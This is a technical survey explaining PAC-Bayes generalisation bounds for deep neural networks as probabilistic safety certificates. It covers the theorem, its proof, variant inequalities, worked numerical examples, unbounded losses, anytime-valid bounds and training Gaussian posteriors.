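# PAC-Bayes bounds as probabilistic safety guarantees for deep neural networks

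## What a PAC-Bayes bound promises about a trained network

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on how often a trained predictor will err on new data. The user computes it from existing data, and it holds with a confidence level that the user chooses beforehand. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard of success from learning theory. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions the calculation needs, the prior and the posterior, which are named after distributions in Bayesian statistics but need not play the same roles. Much of the current interest is in bounds for deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets from examples.

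Generalisation is a network's performance on data outside its training set, and several writers on safety treat it as a safety property in its own right. Bensalem, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation*, put it first in a list of ten safety and security properties, ahead of robustness, data poisoning and fairness. Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, had already put it first in a shorter list. The textbook *Machine Learning Safety* counts it as a safety risk alongside robustness and privacy. But in one of the textbook's chapters, *Safety and Security Properties*, Huang, Jin and Ruan (2023) warn that models with excellent scores on the usual tests have turned out to carry many other risks. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore addresses one of several safety properties.

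### Risk and empirical risk

Suppose a team has 60,000 labelled pictures and trains a network to sort pictures into ten kinds. A loss function gives each output a number for how wrong it is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the network outputs the wrong label and 0 when it outputs the right one. The risk of a network $h$, written $R(h)$, is its expected loss on a new picture from the data distribution, the source of the pictures and their labels. With 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error.

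*User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) points out that nobody can write down the probability distribution of the images a machine will process in future, so nobody can compute the risk directly. The team can compute the empirical risk $r(h)$, the average loss on its own sample. If the network mislabels 1,200 of the 60,000 pictures, the empirical risk is 2%.

To get from one to the other, the team needs an assumption about where the pictures came from. The standard assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every picture, including the new ones, comes from the same distribution, and that no picture carries information about which others were drawn. Sixty thousand consecutive frames from one video would not be independent. In *Generalization Bounds*, Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2025) describe a bound as a certificate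 of good performance on new data, provided its assumptions hold. They also cover more recent results that relax or drop the i.i.d. assumption, but the basic theorems need it.

### Why counting networks fails

Imagine first that someone wrote down all the weights before collecting a single picture. The 60,000 pictures would then be a fair test of that network, and a standard inequality would apply. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

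$$R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $\delta$ is the confidence parameter, the permitted probability that the bound fails. For $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the square root comes to about 0.006. An empirical risk of 2% would certify a risk of at most 2.6%.

This argument fails for a trained network because, as Alquier stresses, the inequality holds for a network fixed in advance, not for one chosen by looking at the data. Each fixed network has at most a 1% chance of looking much better on the sample than it is. Among a million networks, as many as ten thousand, on average, may look much better than they are. Training is a search for networks that look good on the sample, so it can easily select one of those.

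The oldest repair is to count the possible networks. If there are $M$ of them, we can allow each one a failure probability of only $\delta/M$. The chance that the inequality fails for any of them is then at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it holds for all $M$ at once, including the one that training produces. The bound is looser because $\ln(M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$.

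For neural networks that price is absurd. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. The square root comes to about 13.6, and the bound limits the error rate to roughly 1,360%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous: it is no better than what anyone knows without data, namely that an error rate cannot exceed 100%. With 60,000 pictures, counting turns vacuous at around 5,400 weights of 32 bits each, which is tiny by any modern standard. (Escaping vacuity is a low bar, of course. A limit of 99% is not vacuous and is of no use to anybody.)

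### What the prior does

Nothing forces the team to share the failure probability out equally. It can fix a distribution $P$ over networks before seeing the sample, and give each network the share $\delta P(h)$. The shares still add up to $\delta$. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, writes the result for a countable set of predictors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$,

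$$R(h) \le r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound now depends on the prior probability of the trained network rather than on the total number of networks. If that probability was $2^{-1000}$, the square root is about 0.076 and the certified risk is below 10%. The counting bound is the special case in which the prior assigns every network the same probability.

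The prior $P$ need not express anyone's belief. McAllester states that the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true. A prior that puts its weight on the wrong networks gives a bound that is large but still correct.

The team must, however, choose the prior without looking at the sample on which it computes the bound. A network that has memorised all 60,000 labels and guesses at random on every other picture has an empirical risk of zero, but its risk is 90% if the ten labels are equally common. If the team could put the whole prior on this network after training, so that $P(h)=1$, the formula would give a bound below 1% on its risk.

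### The bound

In theory, weights are real numbers, and a smooth prior over them gives any single network probability zero. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous again, as McAllester notes of results of this kind. PAC-Bayes avoids this by certifying a distribution over networks instead of a single one.

After training, the team picks a second distribution $Q$ over networks, called the posterior. It might centre $Q$ on the trained weights and add a little random noise to each. The bound then covers the Gibbs predictor, which draws a fresh network from $Q$ for each new picture. Its risk $R(Q)$ is the average of $R(h)$ over networks drawn from $Q$, and its empirical risk $r(Q)$ is the same average of $r(h)$. Most teams want to deploy one fixed network, and extending the guarantee to that network requires a further argument.

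The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If $Q$ is $P$ restricted to a region with prior probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, so each halving of $p$ adds about 0.69.

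In words, the theorem is this: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every posterior has a risk no greater than its empirical risk plus a term that grows with its KL divergence from the prior and shrinks as the sample grows. McAllester gives it, for losses between 0 and 1, as

$$R(Q) \le r(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}}$$

Tighter versions exist, but they have the same ingredients. The number on the right, for one particular posterior, is its risk certificate. For 60,000 pictures, an empirical risk of 2% and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives:

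| KL divergence | Added to the empirical risk | Risk certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 points | 3.2% |
| 500 | 6.6 points | 8.6% |
| 5,000 | 20.4 points | 22.4% |
| 50,000 | 64.6 points | 66.6% |
| 120,000 | 100 points | vacuous |

These figures show why useful bounds for large networks are hard to get. If training narrowed each of a million independent weights to half of its prior range, the divergence would be about 693,000, nearly six times the value at which the bound becomes vacuous. A useful bound therefore needs a posterior that stays broad in most directions, or a prior that was already close to the trained weights. A broad posterior helps only if the networks around the trained one also do well on the sample. This is why, as Alquier puts it, flatter minima lead to tighter bounds. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss.

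The inequality holds for every posterior $Q$ at once, so the team may look at the data and pick $Q$ by any method. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the prior and the statistical model fix the posterior uniquely through Bayes' rule. Shawe-Taylor (2023) compares the two in *Statistical Learning Theory for Modern Machine Learning* and notes that the PAC-Bayes guarantee holds for any prior, any posterior and any data distribution.

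### What the confidence refers to

Alquier gives an error bound of 0.12 at 99% confidence as an example of the kind of certificate a user gets. This does not mean there is a 99% chance that this network errs on at most 12% of new pictures.

The sample is the only random thing in the theorem. If a hundred teams each collected their own 60,000 pictures from the same source, trained their own network and computed their own certificate at $\delta = 0.01$, on average at most one certificate would be lower than its network's true risk. For any single team, the sample and the network's true risk are fixed and the certificate is either right or wrong, so the 99% describes the procedure rather than that team's certificate. Shawe-Taylor compares it to the confidence level of a statistical test and calls $\delta$ the probability of being misled by the training set. Finding the probability that one particular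 network's certificate is right would require a Bayesian analysis, and the answer would depend on the prior being sound.

Raising the confidence level barely loosens the bound. In the row of the table with a divergence of 5,000, tightening $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the certificate by about two hundredths of a percentage point. The distance from the prior has a much larger effect. A high confidence level therefore doesn't mean the bound is tight, and a reader should look at the limit on the risk first.

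### Where the idea came from

The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which Valiant asked which concepts a machine can learn from data in a realistic number of steps. The guarantees that followed cover whole classes of predictors, whatever the learning algorithm. For infinite classes, they use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of the richness of the class, instead of the number of predictors. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson began bringing Bayesian ideas into these guarantees in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997), and McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), McAllester offered theorems for arbitrary priors as an alternative to the VC dimension. He aimed to let users build in what they know about a problem while keeping a guarantee that holds in every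 i.i.d. setting. The subject stayed fairly specialised for the next two decades. Alquier credits part of the later surge of interest to Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, who successfully applied the bounds to neural networks in 2017.

### An average rate beside a verified property

A risk certificate limits only the average error over the data distribution, so the error on some kinds of input can be much higher. A network with a certificate of 3% could mislabel every picture taken at night if night pictures make up less than 3% of the distribution.

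Engineers who want to rule out particular failures use formal verification, which tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in a specified region. The usual statement is local robustness, which means that the network's label for a known picture stays the same under every small change to its pixels up to a set size. In one common method, which Huang outlines, the verifier encodes the whole network and the permitted inputs as constraints and passes them to a solver. A successful proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the region and involves no sample and no $\delta$.

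A toy example shows how the two kinds of guarantee differ. The input is a single number, a brightness between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely, and the right label is "day" above 0.5 and "night" below. Network A outputs the right label everywhere except between 0.700 and 0.701, where it outputs "night". Its risk is only 0.1%, but it lacks the property "every input within 0.05 of 0.72 gets the label day", because it labels 0.7005 "night". Network B is right on all inputs from 0.67 to 0.77 and wrong on all others, so a verifier can prove that it has this property even though its risk is 90%.

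Network A's flaw could be far narrower. If the bad strip were one ten-millionth wide, a sample of 60,000 inputs would miss it more than 99% of the time. This hardly matters to someone who cares about the average rate, but it matters a lot if an attacker can choose the input. Real networks do have such flaws. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that even the most accurate networks fail to be robust, and argues that they cannot learn robustness from data alone, since the property concerns inputs outside the data set.

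Verification leaves Network B's problem unsolved. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) object that current methods target small regions around known inputs and so give no guarantee for inputs far from them, which a deployed network will very probably encounter. They propose verifying global properties instead, such as monotonicity (the output never falls when a given input rises). *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that the field still centres on robustness.

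Even a global proof would not yield an error rate, because a verifier needs a formal statement to prove, and nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a pedestrian". People train networks on examples because they lack such a formula. Estimating how often a network will label pictures correctly in use requires labelled data, and a bound computed from that data comes with a failure probability $\delta$ and an assumption about where the data came from.

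## Choosing the inequality and computing the number

There are dozens of PAC-Bayes inequalities, and they can give very different certificates for the same network. Alquier recalls often having to reject papers as a conference reviewer because they re-proved known bounds or proposed weaker ones. Most of these inequalities follow from one short proof, which shows exactly what a certificate depends on.

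### The proof

We need a measure of how far a network's empirical risk lies from its risk. A good one is the binary KL divergence, which is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability $q$ and the other with probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\,\big(\ln q - \ln p\big) + (1-q)\,\big(\ln(1-q) - \ln(1-p)\big)$$

It is zero when $q=p$ and grows as the two move apart. (Lower-case kl compares two numbers. Upper-case KL compares two distributions over networks.)

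Take a single network $h$, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that for $n \ge 8$

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(h)\|R(h))}\right] \le 2\sqrt{n}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over all samples the team might have drawn. If large gaps between $r(h)$ and $R(h)$ were at all common, the exponential would make this average enormous, so the inequality means that large gaps are exponentially rare. The i.i.d. assumption enters here. With 0–1 loss, every picture has the same chance $R(h)$ of producing an error and the errors are independent, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. Maurer writes the average as a sum over the possible numbers of errors. The unknown risk cancels out of the sum, leaving a quantity that depends only on $n$. Losses that take values between 0 and 1 can only make the average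 smaller.

What holds for each fixed network also holds on average over networks drawn from the prior. Define

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(h)\|R(h))}\right]$$

Then $\mathbb{E}_S[Z] \le 2\sqrt{n}$, because we can swap the average over samples with the average over networks. The swap is valid only if the prior $P$ is the same for every sample, so the team must choose $P$ without looking at the data.

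By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ exceeds $m/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So $Z$, which does not depend on the posterior, satisfies $Z \le 2\sqrt{n}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample.

It enters through the change-of-measure inequality, which Alquier traces to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. For any function $\varphi$ of a network and any posterior $Q$,

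$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\varphi(h)}\right]$$

To see why, subtract the KL divergence from the left-hand side, which gives the average under $Q$ of $\ln\left(e^{\varphi(h)}P(h)/Q(h)\right)$. The logarithm is concave, so moving it outside the average cannot decrease the value. $Q$ then cancels, leaving the logarithm of the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ under $P$. The inequality can be nearly exact. Suppose $\varphi$ is 10 for one network with prior probability 1/1000 and zero for all others, and $Q$ puts all its probability on that network. The left-hand side is 10, and the right-hand side is about 10.04, the sum of a KL divergence of 6.91 and a log-average of 3.14 before rounding.

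Now set $\varphi(h) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(h)\|R(h))$, which makes the last term $\ln Z$. Because kl is convex, the divergence between the averages $r(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ is no larger than the average divergence. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le B, \qquad B = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}}{n}$$

The bound holds for all posteriors at once because the only random event in the proof concerns $Z$, which depends on the sample and the prior alone. Once $Z$ is small enough, the rest of the proof is algebra that holds for any $Q$. A team can therefore train a hundred posteriors on the same data and report the best certificate without adjusting $\delta$.

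Maurer names Markov's inequality as the loosest step. For 0–1 loss, the average in the first step is at least $\sqrt{n}$ unless the network is always right or always wrong, so this proof cannot remove the term $\ln(2\sqrt{n})$. The term hardly affects the bound, since it is 6.2 for 60,000 images, while the KL divergence of a neural network is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

### Three forms of the bound

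The inequality just derived is the Seeger–Langford bound with Maurer's logarithmic term. The risk appears inside kl, so bounding it requires inverting kl numerically.

McAllester's square-root bound avoids this by way of Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. Substituting it gives

$$R(Q) \le r(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

This is slightly tighter than McAllester's 2003 version, though with tens of thousands of examples the two differ by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

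Olivier Catoni's bound, from the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), has an extra parameter $\lambda > 0$, which the user must fix before seeing the data:

$$R(Q) \le \frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\, r(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}\right)\right]$$

The same proof gives this bound with a different measure of the gap between $r(h)$ and $R(h)$. Under 0–1 loss, the average in the first step is then exactly 1, so the $\ln(2\sqrt{n})$ term disappears. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the empirical risk gets against the KL divergence. For a given $\lambda$, the posterior that minimises the bound is the prior with each network's probability multiplied by $e^{-\lambda r(h)}$ and then rescaled. A large $\lambda$ concentrates the posterior on networks that fit the sample well.

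Germain and colleagues showed that the proof works for any convex measure of the gap. Alquier, summarizing later work, says that no such measure seems to give a smaller bound on average than kl does, apart from the logarithmic term. So there is not much left to gain from new inequalities of this kind when the loss is bounded.

### Computing the certificate

Suppose the team has $n = 60{,}000$ pictures, an empirical risk of 0.03, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and $\delta = 0.05$. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The logarithmic term is 9.19, so $B = 5{,}009.19/60{,}000 = 0.0835$.

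The square-root bound is $0.03 + \sqrt{0.0835/2} = 0.234$.

For the Seeger–Langford bound, the team needs the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.03\|p) \le 0.0835$. Finding it is called inverting the binary KL divergence. No closed formula exists, but kl rises steadily as $p$ increases from 0.03, so bisection works. The divergence is 0.037 at $p = 0.10$, which is within the limit, and 0.130 at 0.20, which exceeds it. It is 0.080 at 0.15 and 0.089 at 0.16, so the answer lies between those two, and further halving gives 0.154. Twenty halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 locate the answer to within one millionth. The program should return the upper end of the last interval, since the lower end could be slightly too small to be a valid bound.

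Swapping the arguments and solving $\mathrm{kl}(p\|0.03) = 0.0835$ gives 0.122, a tighter certificate that the theorem does not support. The preprint of Alquier's tutorial defines the inverse this way, so anyone who programs the bound from that definition will get the same wrong number.

The same posterior on the same data thus gets a certificate of 23.4% or 15.4%, depending only on the formula. The gap arises because the average error fluctuates less when errors are rare. For a network with risk $p$, the variance of the 0–1 loss on one picture is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is a half but only 0.029 when $p$ is 0.03. Pinsker's inequality treats every network as if its variance were 0.25, while the binary KL divergence accounts for the lower variance. With the same $B$ and an empirical risk of 50%, the two formulas nearly agree, at 70.4% and 69.6%. With an empirical risk of zero, they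 give 20.4% and 8.0%, and the inverted bound is $1-e^{-B}$, which is at most $B$. If the KL divergence between posterior and prior stays the same, this bound shrinks like $1/n$, whereas the square-root bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Alquier considers this faster rate very important for deep networks, because they can usually classify their training data perfectly.

Between the two extremes lie several closed formulas that approximate the inverse. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, derive one that is simple enough for a pocket calculator:

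$$R(Q) \le r(Q) + B + \sqrt{2\,r(Q)\,B}$$

It gives 18.4% in the example, and an older formula by Thiemann and colleagues gives 22.3%. Such formulas are useful during training, because the inverted bound is hard to minimise over posteriors. There is no reason to use them for the final certificate, since they all follow from the Seeger–Langford bound, so they cannot be tighter and can be substantially looser. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) compares the formulas on language models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe. Square-root bounds were about 1.5 percentage points looser than the inverted bound on average, and Thiemann's formula was about 6.9 points looser. Thiemann's formula is tighter than the square-root bound in the worked example but looser in that comparison, so the ranking of the approximations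 depends on the case.

The team cannot compute $r(Q)$ exactly when $Q$ covers infinitely many networks, so it estimates $r(Q)$ by drawing networks from $Q$. Suppose it draws 10,000 networks and their average empirical risk is 3%. If it allows a further failure probability of 0.01 for the sampling, it can conclude that $r(Q)$ is at most 3.55%. The certificate then rises from 15.4% to 16.4%, and the total failure probability from 0.05 to 0.06. Drawing more networks brings the bound on $r(Q)$ closer to the estimate but takes more computation.

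### The ratio that decides the result

The bound depends less on the choice of formula than on the ratio of the KL divergence to the sample size. In the table, the empirical risk is 3% and $\delta$ is 0.05 throughout.

| Sample size | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence / sample size | Square-root bound | Inverted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 500 | 0.0083 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 600,000 | 5,000 | 0.0083 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
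| 6,000 | 500 | 0.083 | 23.6% | 15.5% |
| 60,000 | 5,000 | 0.083 | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| 600,000 | 50,000 | 0.083 | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| 60,000 | 50,000 | 0.83 | 67.6% | 62.6% |

Rows with the same ratio of divergence to sample size have almost the same certificate, even when one sample is a hundred times the size of another. Collecting ten times as much data therefore helps about as much as cutting the divergence to a tenth. But the divergence often grows with the sample, because a posterior that fits more data tends to move further from the prior, and then extra data helps less than it would if the divergence stayed fixed.

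The team can also work backwards from a target risk to the largest KL divergence it allows. To certify a risk of at most 5% in this example, $B$ must be no more than $\mathrm{kl}(0.03\|0.05) = 0.0049$. With 60,000 pictures, this allows a KL divergence of about 284 nats, or 410 bits. A certificate of 10% allows about 2,180 nats. These limits are very small for a network with a million weights, and meeting them depends mostly on choosing a good prior and training with the bound in mind.

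### Choosing λ, and why the best choice gives the inverted bound

Catoni's bound is very sensitive to its parameter $\lambda$. In the worked example, the best value is about 106,000, which gives a certificate of 15.4%. The certificate rises to 17.0% at $\lambda = 60{,}000$, 31.8% at 600,000, and 87% at 6,000. The team must choose $\lambda$ before training, but the best value depends on the empirical risk and the KL divergence, which they learn only afterward.

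The traditional solution, which Alquier describes, is to fix a list of candidate values of $\lambda$ in advance and divide $\delta$ among them. A list of a hundred values adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, and the user may then pick the best value after training. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a cleaner alternative, a version of Catoni's bound that holds for every $\lambda > 0$ simultaneously but restores the term $\ln(2\sqrt{n})$ (or a slightly smaller one). In the example, this raises the certificate by about 0.01 percentage points.

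Minimising this version over $\lambda$ gives exactly the number that comes from inverting the binary KL divergence. The reason is that for $p \ge q$ the divergence is itself a maximum:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = \max_{t \geq 0}\left\{-tq - \ln\left(1-p\,(1-e^{-t})\right)\right\}$$

A maximum is at most $B$ precisely when every member of the family is at most $B$. So the single condition $\mathrm{kl}(r(Q)\|R(Q)) \le B$ is the same as a whole collection of conditions, one for each $t$. Solve any one of them for the risk and the result is

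$$R(Q) \le \frac{1-e^{-t\,r(Q)-B}}{1-e^{-t}}$$

which is Catoni's formula with $\lambda = nt$. The risk has to satisfy all of these limits, so the smallest one is the certificate, and it must coincide with the largest $p$ that bisection finds. Lamb and colleagues use the equivalence in practice and compute their certificates by minimising over $\lambda$. The λ form has the advantage that, for any fixed $\lambda$, the best posterior is known. A training procedure can therefore alternate between improving the posterior and improving $\lambda$.

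Someone checking another team's certificate should find out which version of the bound it uses, because tuning $\lambda$ on the data invalidates the original version but not the one that holds simultaneously for all $\lambda$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report that Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021), in papers on unbounded losses, optimised $\lambda$ on the data without accounting for this in their bounds. Hellström and Durisi later repaired their proof.

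### Losses without an upper limit

The bounds so far require a loss between 0 and 1. The error rate meets this requirement, but many common losses do not. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label, so it has no upper limit. The squared error in predicting a quantity has no upper limit either.

The proof fails at the step that bounds the risk of a single fixed network. If one input in a million has a loss of ten million, that input contributes 10 to the risk, but a sample of 60,000 will probably not contain it. No calculation on the sample can reveal the problem, so the user has to assume something about how often large losses occur.

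A common assumption is that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its extreme values are no more frequent than those of a normal distribution with some variance $\sigma^2$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues then obtain, as long as the KL divergence is no larger than $n$,

$$R(Q) \le r(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{en}{\delta}\right)}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 1/2$, the value for losses between 0 and 1, this is McAllester's bound with a slightly larger logarithm. They also prove a bound that assumes only a finite average squared loss. An earlier bound for heavy-tailed losses, from Holland's *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019), also requires a bounded third moment and replaces the empirical risk with a more robust estimate. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, this bound also contains a term that may grow with the sample size.

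*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) covers squared error and cross-entropy by allowing each network its own upper limit on the loss, whereas the standard theorem requires one limit for all networks. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) replaces the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in the proof with a new family of inequalities, which yields bounds that use divergences other than KL and hold for sub-Gaussian losses. Alternatives to KL are worth seeking because, in some known cases, a learning algorithm generalises well but its KL divergence is so large that the bound is vacuous.

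All these results require assuming a value for $\sigma$ or for the average squared loss, and if that value is too low, the safety certificate is wrong. It is usually safer to certify a bounded loss. Lamb and colleagues, for example, use the Brier score to get a guarantee on a model's stated probabilities. This score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so for a yes-or-no question it always lies between 0 and 1.

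### Sample sizes not fixed in advance

The standard theorem also requires the team to fix $n$ in advance. If the team recomputes its certificate after every new batch of labelled pictures and stops as soon as the number looks good enough, the bound has many chances to fail, and the probability that the final certificate is wrong may be well above $\delta$.

A bound is anytime-valid if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds at every sample size simultaneously. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show how to convert any PAC-Bayes bound into one by replacing $\delta$ at each sample size $n$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, which sums to $\delta$ over all $n$. For 60,000 pictures, this adds 22.5 nats to the $\log(1/\delta)$ term and raises the certificate in the worked example by only 0.04 percentage points.

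Jang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the Seeger–Langford bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously if $\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$ replaces $2\sqrt{n}$ inside the logarithm. The new term is smaller for all but the smallest samples, so beyond those a team can use the anytime-valid version by default without loosening the bound.

Their result belongs to a line of work that replaces Markov's inequality with Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale ever crosses a threshold. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its present one. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) turned the approach into a general method, and *Information on trajectories* (2026) recovers the exponential case of that method from a single identity about whole histories of data. On independent data, these methods improve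 on the simple conversion by only a logarithmic term. They are more useful when each example may depend on earlier ones, as when a system learns from a stream of data, because the simple conversion keeps any independence assumption used in the original bound.

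## Choosing the prior and training the distribution over weights

In the worked example, a certificate of 10% allows 2,180 nats, or about 0.002 nats per weight for a network with a million weights.

### What it costs to move a weight

Most work uses Gaussian distributions, because their KL divergence has a simple formula. Each weight gets its own normal distribution, independent of the others. Under the prior, weight $i$ has mean $\mu_{0,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{0,i}$. Under the posterior it has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Then

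$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_{0,i})^2}{\sigma_{0,i}^2} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{0,i}^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_{0,i}^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

The first term increases as the weight's mean moves away from its prior mean. A move of one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence. The remaining terms depend on the change in spread, and they cancel if the posterior is as wide as the prior. Halving the standard deviation adds 0.32 nats. In the example above, a million weights of unchanged spread could each move by only about 7% of a prior standard deviation.

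A wider prior reduces the KL penalty for moving the posterior mean away from the prior mean, but the posterior must then be wide as well, which adds noise that may ruin the network's predictions. If all weights share one prior variance, the best value for it is the average of $(\mu_i-\mu_{0,i})^2+\sigma_i^2$ over all weights. This value is known only after training, when the prior can no longer be chosen freely.

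### From the prior to the certificate

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, set out a procedure that later papers have reused:

1. Fix the prior mean and standard deviation of every weight.
2. Start the posterior at the prior, then adjust its means and standard deviations by gradient descent to minimise a formula for the bound.
3. Draw $m$ networks from the finished posterior and compute their average 0–1 loss on the sample.
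4. Convert that average into an upper limit on the empirical risk $r(Q)$, at the price of a second confidence parameter $\delta'$.
5. Put this limit and the KL divergence into the Seeger–Langford bound and invert it.

Gradient descent needs a loss that responds to small changes in the weights, but such changes usually leave the predicted labels unchanged, and therefore the 0–1 loss too. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead train on a surrogate loss, the cross-entropy, bounded between 0 and 1. They treat any probability below 0.00001 as 0.00001, which caps the cross-entropy at 11.5, and then divide by 11.5.

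The weights are random during training, but we can still compute gradients by writing each weight as $\mu_i + \sigma_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is fresh standard normal noise at every step. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to the sampled weight. This is also the gradient for $\mu_i$, and multiplying it by $V_i$ gives the gradient for $\sigma_i$. The KL divergence adds its own gradient, which follows from its formula. Each step takes at most about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

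The formula that the team minimises determines how hard training pulls the posterior back towards the prior. Take the worked example with an empirical risk of 3% and $B = 0.0835$, where $B$ is the KL divergence plus the logarithmic term, divided by $n$. Lowering the empirical risk by one percentage point lowers the inverted bound by 1.86 points, and saving 600 nats lowers it by 1.05 points. For the square-root bound the figures are 1 and 1.22. A team that trains on the square-root bound therefore gives the KL divergence about twice as much weight as it should and ends up with a posterior too close to the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduce the problem with a formula that is tighter whenever the risk is below 25%:

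$$R(Q) \le \left(\sqrt{r(Q)+\tfrac{B}{2}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\right)^2$$

In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) go further and compute the gradient of the inverted bound itself, using implicit differentiation, which doesn't require a closed formula. They also correct for the surrogate by estimating, during training, how many points of 0–1 loss correspond to each point of cross-entropy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, this produced a certificate of 32.5%, against 34.5% for the formula above with the same correction. But when they added an adjustable factor to the KL term and tuned it, every formula reached 31.5%. A well-chosen factor thus works as well as a better formula, and tuning it adds no penalty to the bound, because it changes only the posterior.

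Once training ends, the surrogate and the training formula have done their work and play no part in the certificate. The team draws $m$ networks and finds an average 0–1 loss of $\hat r_m$. Write $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,b)$ for the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le b$. With probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$ over the sample and the draws,

$$R(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat r_m,\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}\right),\ B\right)$$

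With 150,000 draws and $\delta' = 0.01$, the inner inversion typically adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to an empirical risk of around 3%.

### Centring the prior at zero

Zero is the obvious centre for the prior if you know nothing about the trained weights. In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana used such a prior to compute some of the first non-vacuous certificates for neural networks. They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 artificial cases and on 200 cases from ADULT, a public benchmark.

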